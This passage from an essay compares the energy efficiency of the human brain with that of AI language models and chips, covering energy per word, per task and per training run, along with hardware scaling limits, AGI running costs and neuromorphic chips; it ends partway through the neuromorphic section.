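*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) calculates that the brain uses about 6 joules per spoken word, based on a power draw of 20 watts and a median speaking rate of about 200 words a minute. The figure would be 12 joules at 100 words a minute and 4 at 300. The paper compares this with measurements of 12 language models from *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), which meters GPUs while they serve realistic requests. The models ran on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip or its successor. Assuming two tokens to a word, they used clearly less energy per word than people do. That assumption favours the brain, since a common rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words.

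Figures for commercial services show a smaller gap between AI and the brain. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them to include the whole server and the building's cooling and power supply, which GPU measurements leave out. A short chatbot answer of 250 to 500 tokens used an estimated 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules. At two tokens per word, that is 5 to 10 joules per word, about the same as a brain uses.

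The brain also sees, moves and regulates the body while it talks, so the comparison depends on how much of its energy is attributed to the words. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all of it, because a brain can't switch its other functions off. Counting only the roughly 5% that an active task adds to the brain's energy use gives one watt, or 0.3 joules a word, and makes the brain easily the more efficient. But a brain can't work without a body, and a whole body uses about 100 watts, or 30 joules a word. There is little reason to leave out the heart and lungs if the machine's figure includes the data centre's cooling. The machine's figure also depends on what is counted. Google reported 0.10 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant when it counted only the active AI chips, and 0.24 when it added the rest of the servers, idle machines and the building.

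Many models now also produce a long chain of thought (intermediate text, hidden from the user, that the model uses as input as it works) before they answer. *The Energy Cost of Reasoning* (2025) reports an average of 7,845 tokens per query on reasoning benchmarks. If the visible answer is 300 words long and each token takes one joule, the model uses 26 joules for each word the user reads. People also think before they speak. The brain of someone who thinks for ten minutes and then talks for a minute and a half uses 46 joules per spoken word. The brain uses the least energy per word, six joules, when a person talks without stopping.

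### Energy per operation

Olin-Ammentorp also compared brains and chips by how many operations they perform per joule. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each handles an average of 0.7 spikes a second. Dividing the total by the brain's power use of 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey fell below the lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers approached or passed it. If the trend in efficiency continues, within a decade a digital multiplication could take no more energy than a synaptic operation.

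The result is sensitive to the assumed firing rate. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, the brain performs only 0.8 to 8 trillion operations per joule, and more of the chips exceed the lower limit. Counting operations the same way for both would favor the brain, because chip makers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while a synapse does the equivalent of both at once. Olin-Ammentorp concedes that treating a synapse as a multiplier is an oversimplification.

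The brain is much further ahead in storage. A synapse's size can encode about 4.7 bits, so all the synapses together hold 59 to 590 terabytes. The largest memory on any of the 170 systems was 288 gigabytes, 200 to 2,000 times less. Machines can match the brain's energy per word partly because the models they run are so much smaller. A trillion weights at four bits each take up half a terabyte. An H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading a 59-terabyte model once would take it about 18 seconds.

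### What happens when a model serves one user

Machines reach these efficiencies only by batching. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as:

E(b) = (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the weights once, and m is the extra energy for each request. With invented values of 9 joules for k and 1 joule for m, a token takes 10 joules in a batch of one, 1.9 in a batch of ten and 1.09 in a batch of a hundred. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports the same downward trend in measurements of four language models on Nvidia's B200 chip. Larger batches make each user wait longer between tokens, and beyond a certain size they add delay without saving energy.

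Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran seven model configurations on a server with eight H100s, first with full batches and then with one request at a time. Each token took 6.6 times as much energy on average when requests ran one at a time, with results ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times. The server produced tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power draw fell only by a factor of 1.5.

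In the single-user test, each token took 9.8 joules on a model that uses 12 billion weights at each step, and 33 joules on one that uses 70 billion. At two tokens to a word, that is about 20 to 66 joules a word, or three to eleven times the brain's 6. An eight-GPU server is poorly suited to one user, but the chips in smaller machines can be less efficient. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as personal-computer chips running the same models.

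*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* criticises tests that run one request at a time because commercial services don't work that way. That criticism is fair for chatbots, but a robot or laptop without a network connection normally serves a single user. The brain still has a clear lead in that setting, because its efficiency doesn't depend on handling many users' requests at once. This supports one part of Zador and colleagues' argument, that inefficiency limits where AI can be deployed.

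Long answers make batching less effective, even in a data centre. For each request, a model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in a KV cache. As answers grow, these caches fill the chip's memory, so fewer requests fit in a batch. When Yang and Armour let four models write up to 128,000 tokens, the last tokens took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the start.

### Energy per answer and per task

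A watt-hour runs a brain for three minutes. Bahi's reference values therefore convert easily into brain time:

| Work done by the AI | Energy (watt-hours) | Range | Brain time at 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 9 minutes |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
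| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

The evidence for the first row is fairly good. In a June 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but he gave no method. Google measured its figure of 0.24 watt-hours across its own machines. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* modelled large services, got a median of 0.31 watt-hours, and found that well-known estimates based on less realistic conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. So a person who needs more than about a minute to produce the same answer uses more energy than the machine.

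On harder questions, energy use depends heavily on the choice of model. Yang and Armour tested models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest with fifteen problems in three hours. Among configurations that got at least 80% right, each correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy. At Google, other equipment and overheads multiply such figures by about 1.7, which would make the range 2.6 to 85 watt-hours. A contestant's brain uses 60 watt-hours in three hours, or 4 per correct answer for someone who solves all fifteen problems and 12 for someone who solves five. The most efficient configuration uses less energy per correct answer than either contestant, while the least efficient uses more than the 60 watt-hours of a contestant who solves only one problem.

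Yang and Armour compared 82 model configurations across seven benchmarks and found that 61 of them used more energy than another that scored at least as well. One IBM model used 1,307 watt-hours and scored 77.6, while a Google model used 49 watt-hours and scored 79.5. Turning on extended reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised scores by a median of 4.5 points, but eight of 44 models scored lower with it. Some of these did so because they reached their token limit before answering.

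The evidence on agents' energy use is much weaker, since it comes from two people who analysed their own logs. One of them, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, estimated that his median prompt used about 150 watt-hours, some 600 times as much as a chatbot query. (Fast Company Middle East prints this as kilowatt-hours, but the ratio only makes sense with watt-hours.) An agent calls its model many times, and each call passes the accumulated text through the model again. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) found that 94.8% of the tokens in a record of coding agents' work were text the model had already processed. Services keep the intermediate results for such text, so rereading it takes less energy than reading it afresh, but no provider discloses how much less. Hausfather tried values from 1% to 25%, which accounts for most of the range in his estimates. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* estimates energy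 use at about 25 times the figure from EcoLogits, a common tool for such calculations, and calculates that starting each task with an empty history would cut energy use by about 60%.

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) directly measured the energy use of an agent that had a machine to itself, running a model with 27 billion weights on a standard set of programming tasks. The system drew 1,406 watts on average, as much as 70 brains, and readings from the GPU alone missed about 44% of the energy. To use less energy than a programmer's brain, this agent would have to finish an hour of the programmer's work within 51 seconds. An agent in a data centre would have more time because it shares its chips.

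A model that uses less energy per token can still use more energy per task. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that storing weights in four bits generally saved energy per token, but the compressed models sometimes needed so many more tokens that completing a task took up to 3.5 times as much energy.

Whether an agent uses less energy than a brain therefore depends mostly on how long a person would have taken to do the task. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours roughly matches the brain on a job that would fill a programmer's working day, but uses more than seven times the brain's energy on a job that would take an hour. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks and asked chatbots twenty questions a day, the average draw would be 63 gigawatts. That is close to the draw of all the world's data centres in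 2026, and about three times the 20 gigawatts that those people's brains draw.

### Energy per education

The brain's biggest advantage is in learning. At 20 watts, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman Wants 7 Trillion* gives about 50 gigawatt-hours for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would power about 14,000 brains for their first twenty years, or about 2,900 people if we count the whole body, at 100 watts. Olin-Ammentorp prefers the 100-watt figure because the body helps gather the experience the brain learns from. On that basis, 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Differences in how much data people and models need explain part of the gap.

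Because a trained model can be copied, the energy used to train it can be spread over far more work than one person can do. A person who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours in total. Spread over that career, the energy the brain uses in its first twenty years adds 49 watt-hours to each hour of work, more than twice what the brain uses during the hour itself. ChatGPT was handling a billion messages a day by December 2024, according to OpenAI. If one model answered that many for a year, a 50-gigawatt-hour training run would add 0.14 watt-hours to each message, less than half the energy needed to answer it. To match the human figure of 49 watt-hours per hour, the model would have to do work that would take people about a billion hours. A popular model could do that much, but a specialised one with a few hundred users could not.

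Altman went further at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. Besides twenty years of food, he wanted to count the evolution of the "100 billion people that have ever lived" toward each person's energy use (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*). If those people lived for 30 years on average, their brains used roughly 530,000 terawatt-hours in total, more than ten million times the energy used to train GPT-4. But if a model's users share the energy of its training, living people should share the energy of their ancestors. Divided among eight billion people, the total is about 66 megawatt-hours each. Even with the energy of a childhood added, each person's share is only about one seven-hundredth of the energy used to train GPT-4.

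Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people designed the chips and the training methods. Any energy counted for human evolution and the growth of science therefore belongs in the totals for both humans and AI. Some of Altman's critics objected to the comparison itself rather than to its arithmetic. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, said he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

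Altman made a stronger argument when he objected to comparing the energy used to train a model with what it takes "a human to do one inference query", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair bleats Sam Altman*. He proposed comparing the energy a trained person and a trained model use per answer, and thought AI had "probably" caught up by that measure. The figures above support him for short answers that would take a person more than a minute, but nobody has good enough data to tell whether he is right about agents.

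### How fast machines are improving

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured progress by dividing a model's accuracy by the watts its chip draws. They ran more than 20 models, each using no more than 20 billion weights per token, on about a million chat and reasoning questions, one question at a time. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, because newer chips also finish sooner. Over the same period, the share of questions these models could handle rose from 23% to 71%.

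The per-joule figure is more useful because watts don't account for how long a task takes. Any such ratio can also make a model that uses little energy look good even if its answers are poor, which is why Yang and Armour report scores and energy separately.

Google reports a much faster gain, with the energy for its median Gemini prompt falling 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Yang and Armour, by contrast, found no detectable trend in energy per benchmark point among models released between July 2024 and August 2026. These results are compatible because they measure different things. Google's figure includes every change to its models, chips and software, and possibly to what users ask. Yang and Armour ran old and new models on the same equipment, which excludes progress in hardware and serving software. They also had few models from before mid-2025. Scores rose over time, but energy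 use tended to rise with them. Among successive models of the same family and size, newer versions without extended reasoning scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy, while newer versions with extended reasoning scored slightly lower and used slightly less energy.

Even large energy savings would have a limited effect on the cost of running AI. Yang and Armour priced enough hardware to match the output of one workstation GPU. Depending on the type of chip, the hardware cost $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand, while a year of electricity for the chips cost $500 to $1,700.

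## Can today's kind of chips scale far enough?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so the brain's efficiency would matter little if chips kept getting better and cheaper. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Tim Dettmers argues that this progress has nearly stopped. Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods of storing a model's weights in fewer bits.

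Dettmers starts from the point that computation is physical. Moving data to where a computer does arithmetic takes time and energy. Smaller transistors reduce the time and energy that arithmetic takes, but a bigger memory takes up more room, so some of its data is farther from the processor. This is why a chip's large caches are slower than its small ones, although both use the same technology. As transistors shrink, memory therefore takes more time and energy relative to arithmetic, and it already fills most of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that a designer could easily fit 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but that no memory could keep it supplied with data.

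His next premise is that "linear progress needs exponential resources". Each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing as the one before. In the past, he argues, better GPUs supplied that computing. But he thinks GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once. His list includes 16-bit arithmetic, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers (Tensor Cores), stacked high-bandwidth memory, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Going below four bits brings trade-offs instead of clear gains. The remaining gains come from better ways of linking chips in racks and data centres, and he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, growth has to come from spending alone, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

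Dettmers sees the same kind of limit in biology. He argues that if human brains were any larger, a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for both her own brain and her baby's. The comparison is weak because a data centre, unlike a brain, can get more energy from a second power station.

His definition of AGI is also stricter than most, since it includes physical work, and he doubts that robots will do much of it because data from the physical world costs so much to collect. He still sees current AI as useful, and wrote a month later that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also doesn't expect much from a new architecture, because he considers the transformer close to physically optimal.

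Dan Fu, who works on fast GPU software at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, answered him within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that training runs for models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that inference often used less than 10%. He also argued that models lag behind hardware, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had yet to see what models trained on clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones could do.

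Fu's 20% figure leaves room for a fivefold gain at most. Like the features on Dettmers's list, this is a one-time gain. The computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so perfect utilisation would equal about one year of growth. The low figure for inference also partly supports Dettmers's argument, because chips spend much of their idle time waiting for memory.

### The memory wall on a current chip

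Nvidia's B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, reads 8 terabytes a second from it, and performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Suppose a model with 360 billion 4-bit weights fills that memory. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads every weight once and does a multiplication and an addition with each:

- Reading: 180 gigabytes ÷ 8 terabytes per second = 22.5 milliseconds
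- Arithmetic: 720 billion operations ÷ 9,000 trillion per second = 0.08 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time, and adding chips does not change that proportion. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* calculates that, for a 1.6-terabyte model on 20 of Nvidia's older H100s, reading from memory takes 27 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.05 milliseconds.

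Engineers describe this balance with the ridge point, which *XQuant* (2025) defines as a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. For the B200 it is 1,125 operations per byte. One request needs only four operations per byte (two for each half-byte weight), so the chip has to serve about 280 requests together before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a ridge point of about 295 and needs about 295 requests. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rose almost fourfold from the H100 to the B200, and the necessary batch stayed about the same size only because the weights shrank from 16 bits to four. This is good evidence for part of Dettmers's case, because shorter numbers have made up for the widening gap between arithmetic and bandwidth, and there are few bits left to remove.

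Batching lets a chip read the weights once for many requests, but the chip still has to read each request's KV cache separately, and these caches can be about as large as the model, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Dividing a model among more chips adds bandwidth, but the chips then have to wait for one another. *LIMINAL* (2025), which calculates the limits on how fast hardware can produce tokens, treats this waiting as a separate constraint alongside bandwidth, memory capacity and arithmetic.

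Engineers have several remedies that still use ordinary chips. *XQuant* recomputes parts of the cache as needed, using idle arithmetic capacity to reduce memory traffic. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, call inference a "crisis" because whether AI pays for itself depends on the cost of inference. They propose flash memory with similar bandwidth to today's stacked memory and ten times the capacity, memory stacked directly on the processor, and faster links between chips.

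A machine with as much storage as a brain would face the same limit. If the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, as Olin-Ammentorp calculates, storing that much would take 330 to 3,300 B200s. Each chip reads its own share, so one pass through the whole memory would still take 22.5 milliseconds plus any delay between chips. Arithmetic is much less of a problem, since one B200 performs nine times as many operations a second as Carlsmith's central estimate for the entire brain, although at only four-bit precision.

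### Have chips stopped improving?

Data from the research organisation Epoch AI directly test Dettmers's claim about 2018. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise the result. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, after inflation. Some of that gain came from Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked. But the GB300 still gives 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100 of 2020, which already had Tensor Cores and stacked memory.

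The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. The slow period could easily have been mistaken for the end of progress.

Dettmers could answer that this measure counts arithmetic capacity that sits idle because memory cannot supply data fast enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The new chips were therefore better suited to running agents than their arithmetic alone suggests. The index does not show how much buyers paid for the improvement,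 but its growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

Dettmers is closer to the truth about cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, and training cost by a factor of 3.5. Better chips account for only the remaining factor of about 1.4. But they contributed no more than that in the early 2020s either, so he is wrong that GPU progress offset the rising cost of scaling in the recent past.

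His deadline of one or two years runs to the end of 2027, and the first year has not supported his prediction. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without that training gained 6 points a year. Much of the progress has therefore come from using computers differently as well as from using more of them.

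One large training run does support his doubts about size. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4. The model was disappointing, and they withdrew it in July 2025. Lockwood, who worked on supporting a very large training run, concludes that such machines are not worth their cost. This doesn't show that other ways of using computing power have stopped improving models.

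Fu's point about lag has held up better than his point about utilisation. In Epoch AI's sales data, Blackwell chips made up 20% of spending on AI chips at the end of 2024 and 79% a year later, so most models released in 2025 could not have benefited much from them. Software also takes time to catch up with hardware. SemiAnalysis found that on the day DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model, AMD's MI355X chip could not run the original 4-bit version and had to run an 8-bit version.

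How far such software gains can go depends on whether they multiply. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, the analyst Dylan Patel argues that designing models, software and chips together turns a series of doublings into a hundredfold gain. That would take nearly seven independent doublings. Dettmers expects related ideas to overlap and give much less. But he thinks small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI might build the best model through research instead of scale. If they can, AI could keep improving even after hardware reaches its limit.

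### How much room is left in silicon

Energy efficiency has improved almost as steadily as price. Leading AI chips perform about 40% more operations per joule each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how long this can go on with the present technology, CMOS, on which nearly all digital chips rely. They added up the energy a chip loses when it switches transistors and when it charges the wires between them:

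E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

E is the energy for one operation, Q the energy per transistor switch, and N the number of switches. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of a wire, and V the voltage. Each switch charges at least one wire, so they used the same range for the number of wires as for N.

For each quantity, they chose a range for the lowest value that engineers might reach. A reliable transistor needs at least ten times the Landauer limit in energy each time it switches, and they set the top of the range at 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch during each multiplication, so the minimum is 30 switches. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. They assumed that the voltage could fall from today's 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts.

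Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², so the central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate in about 16 years, with a range of 11 to 21 years.

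The brain performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule if Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is right. The H100 reaches about one thirty-sixth of that with 16-bit numbers. The limit that Ho and colleagues calculate is nearly six times the brain's figure, so ordinary silicon could overtake the brain in operations per joule. If the brain instead does the equivalent of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, it would still be 17 times as efficient as a 16-bit chip at that limit.

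The calculation leaves out analogue chips, optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy they use for switching, any of which might allow a larger gain. But it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and ignores moving data to and from memory, which uses hundreds of times as much energy as the arithmetic. A language model could come nowhere near the 207-fold gain unless engineers cut the energy used to move data by a similar factor.

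The formula also shows that a detail in Dettmers's argument is wrong. He says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance, but the energy needed to charge a wire grows only in proportion to its length. The delay in a plain wire does grow with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both grow with length.

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. That is well beyond the current trend. Hardware gains of 40% a year would improve efficiency by a factor of 29 over the decade, so better models and software would have to supply another factor of about 35. The roadmap relies on improvements in all three, and its target is a goal rather than a forecast.

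### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's figures show several quantities growing at rates that cannot all continue:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading models | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Operations per joule | 1.4× |

Training compute is growing twice as fast as the supply of chips. Developers can keep this up for a while by training for longer or by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of AI computing in 2025, so their share could grow three- to fivefold. After that, their training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if training runs last even longer.

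Memory and packaging are the scarcest parts of that supply. The four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's stacked memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic chips, according to Epoch AI. Factories could make far more AI processors by making fewer chips for phones and laptops, but there is no similar reserve of stacked memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* reports that memory became the main bottleneck during 2025 as the packaging shortage eased, and Epoch AI also reports that memory prices jumped in early 2026. Memory therefore limits how many AI chips companies can build as well as how fast each one runs.

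Power has been less of an obstacle than many expected. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for a single site doubles every ten months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast that Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take until late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026 Epoch AI had found that companies can build gigawatt sites in about two years. It then expected Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The largest site now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million.

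Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a campus of one to five gigawatts could support a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 500 to 15,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. A run spread across many sites in the United States might have 2 to 45 gigawatts. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest existing models and require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

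Money looks like the firmest limit. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $40 billion a year, and its spending has been rising fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would bring its annual spending to more than $2.5 trillion, which no company could raise.

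*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that if developers build training systems costing $140 billion each in 2028, those systems will be about 2,000 times as powerful as the ones of 2022. If spending then stops growing and chips improve by 1.4 times a year, the next factor of 2,000 will take 22 years, or 19 with Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49. This is Dettmers's argument with a later date, and in this form it is persuasive. Computing will probably grow much more in the years to about 2030 than in the years that follow. AGI could still arrive later, since better methods can reduce the computing it takes.

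### What a 20-kilowatt AGI would cost

Suppose an AGI draws 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, and does the work of one person. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs $1.60 an hour.

The chips cost more than the electricity. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so 20 kilowatts is enough to run eleven H100s at 700 watts each, plus cooling and everything else. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, or 60 cents an hour over five years of continuous use. Eleven would cost about $6.50 an hour. If the servers, network and building doubled that figure, the total with electricity would still be under $15 an hour.

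Renting costs more, because the price also has to cover financing, profit and idle time. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, eleven chips cost $33 an hour. An employer would save money by replacing someone who costs $100 an hour, but not someone who costs $25. Idle time also raises the owner's cost, to about $27 in chips per hour of work if the machine works only 40 hours a week.

A chip as efficient as a brain would remove almost all of the $1.60 for electricity, but it would reduce the other $6.50 to $31 only if it were also cheaper to make. So at 1,000 times the brain's power, energy efficiency has little influence on whether AGI is affordable. It starts to matter at around 10,000 times, though the chips would still cost several times as much as the electricity.

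The weak point in this example is the number of chips, since nobody knows how many an AGI would need. A machine with the brain's storage would need at least 330 B200s. At an assumed $5 an hour each, they would cost $1,650 an hour, far too much for one worker. If 280 requests shared the chips, each would cost about $6 an hour, not counting the extra memory for its cache. Because of the memory wall, a large AGI would therefore cost much less per request if it handled many requests at once.

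Prices for a fixed level of ability have also been falling much faster than chip prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. If AGI followed the same pattern, the price of a system that first cost $33 an hour would fall to between $3 and $7 an hour within a year. The paper also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on more expensive models, so the first AGI could cost far more than the rent of eleven chips. It could still become affordable within a few years if prices fell at the same rate.

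### A forecast of 0.4%

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were much more pessimistic about cost. They estimated a 0.4% chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical tasks, for less than $25 an hour. They listed ten events that would all have to happen, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

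Two of the ten conditions concern hardware and energy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that the cost of running AI equivalent to one person would fall below $25 an hour, the lowest probability on their list, and a 46% chance that the world would produce enough additional chips and power. Setting both to 100% raises the forecast from 0.4% to about 5%. Most of the remaining doubt comes from algorithms, the speed of learning, robots, and disruptions such as war.

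A critic questioned where the low figure for running costs came from. He read their estimate of the brain's useful computation as 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and objected that this seemed to assume a precise simulation of neurons. They replied that they did not believe that, and that they expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven before it improved. Their estimate still depends heavily on that number. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip could do the computation.

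More fundamentally, the critic objected to multiplying the ten probabilities, because a war over Taiwan or a chip shortage would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, and very good algorithms could make up for scarce hardware. If the ten factors mostly cause delay, the right method is to add up the delays and see whether they push AGI past 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional, and so already accounted for links between the events. This addresses correlation, but not the objection that a failure at one step need not block the rest. They and the critic agreed that their main disagreement was over how much AI would speed up its own development.

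### Where power is a real limit

A robot's two-kilowatt-hour battery could run a brain for four days, but it would run the 20-kilowatt machine for only six minutes, with nothing left for the motors. Chen and colleagues single out robots and other machines that act in the physical world as having strict limits on energy use and response time. A robot can send its slower planning to a data centre, but it has to keep its balance and avoid collisions even when the connection drops. If general intelligence includes physical work, as Dettmers holds, at least part of the computing has to run on a few hundred watts or less.

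Phones have even less energy to spare than robots. A 15-watt-hour phone battery would run a brain for 45 minutes and the 20-kilowatt machine for less than three seconds. This limit matters less for phones, though, because most requests to a phone can wait for a reply from a data centre. The small models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested can already answer many everyday questions on a personal device, but long chains of reasoning still need the cloud.

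Power also limits how many AGIs could run at once. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 could run 1.5 million systems at 20 kilowatts each if it ran nothing else. A hundred million would need two terawatts, more than half of the electricity the world generates. If engineers achieved the full 207-fold efficiency improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible, and memory and cooling improved as much, each system would draw about 97 watts, roughly as much as a human body, and a hundred million would need less than ten gigawatts. Until chips get closer to that efficiency, the number of systems would depend on how quickly utilities and chip factories could expand.

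## What has brain-inspired hardware achieved?

A chip as efficient as the brain would help most in robots and other machines that run on batteries, and engineers have tried to build one since Mead's work in the 1980s. They copy four features that help the brain run on little power: it keeps memory where it computes, sends few signals, works slowly at low voltage, and does much of its processing in analogue. Chips with some of these features have run language models with up to 8 billion weights, and have used less energy than GPUs in some tests. Savings of a thousandfold or more for language models have appeared only in calculations and simulations.

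Copying the brain's layout does not reproduce its efficiency. The largest neuromorphic machine that *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists is China's Darwin Monkey. It has over two billion artificial neurons and 100 billion synapses on 960 chips, and it draws about 2,000 watts. At the same power per synapse, a machine with as many synapses as the brain (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵) would need 2 to 20 megawatts, as much as a data centre.

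### Memory beside the processor

A chip that keeps each weight beside the circuit that uses it doesn't have to fetch the weight from separate memory, but storing the weights there takes up a lot of the chip. Fast on-chip memory (SRAM) needs six transistors per bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its cells have barely shrunk in recent generations of chips.

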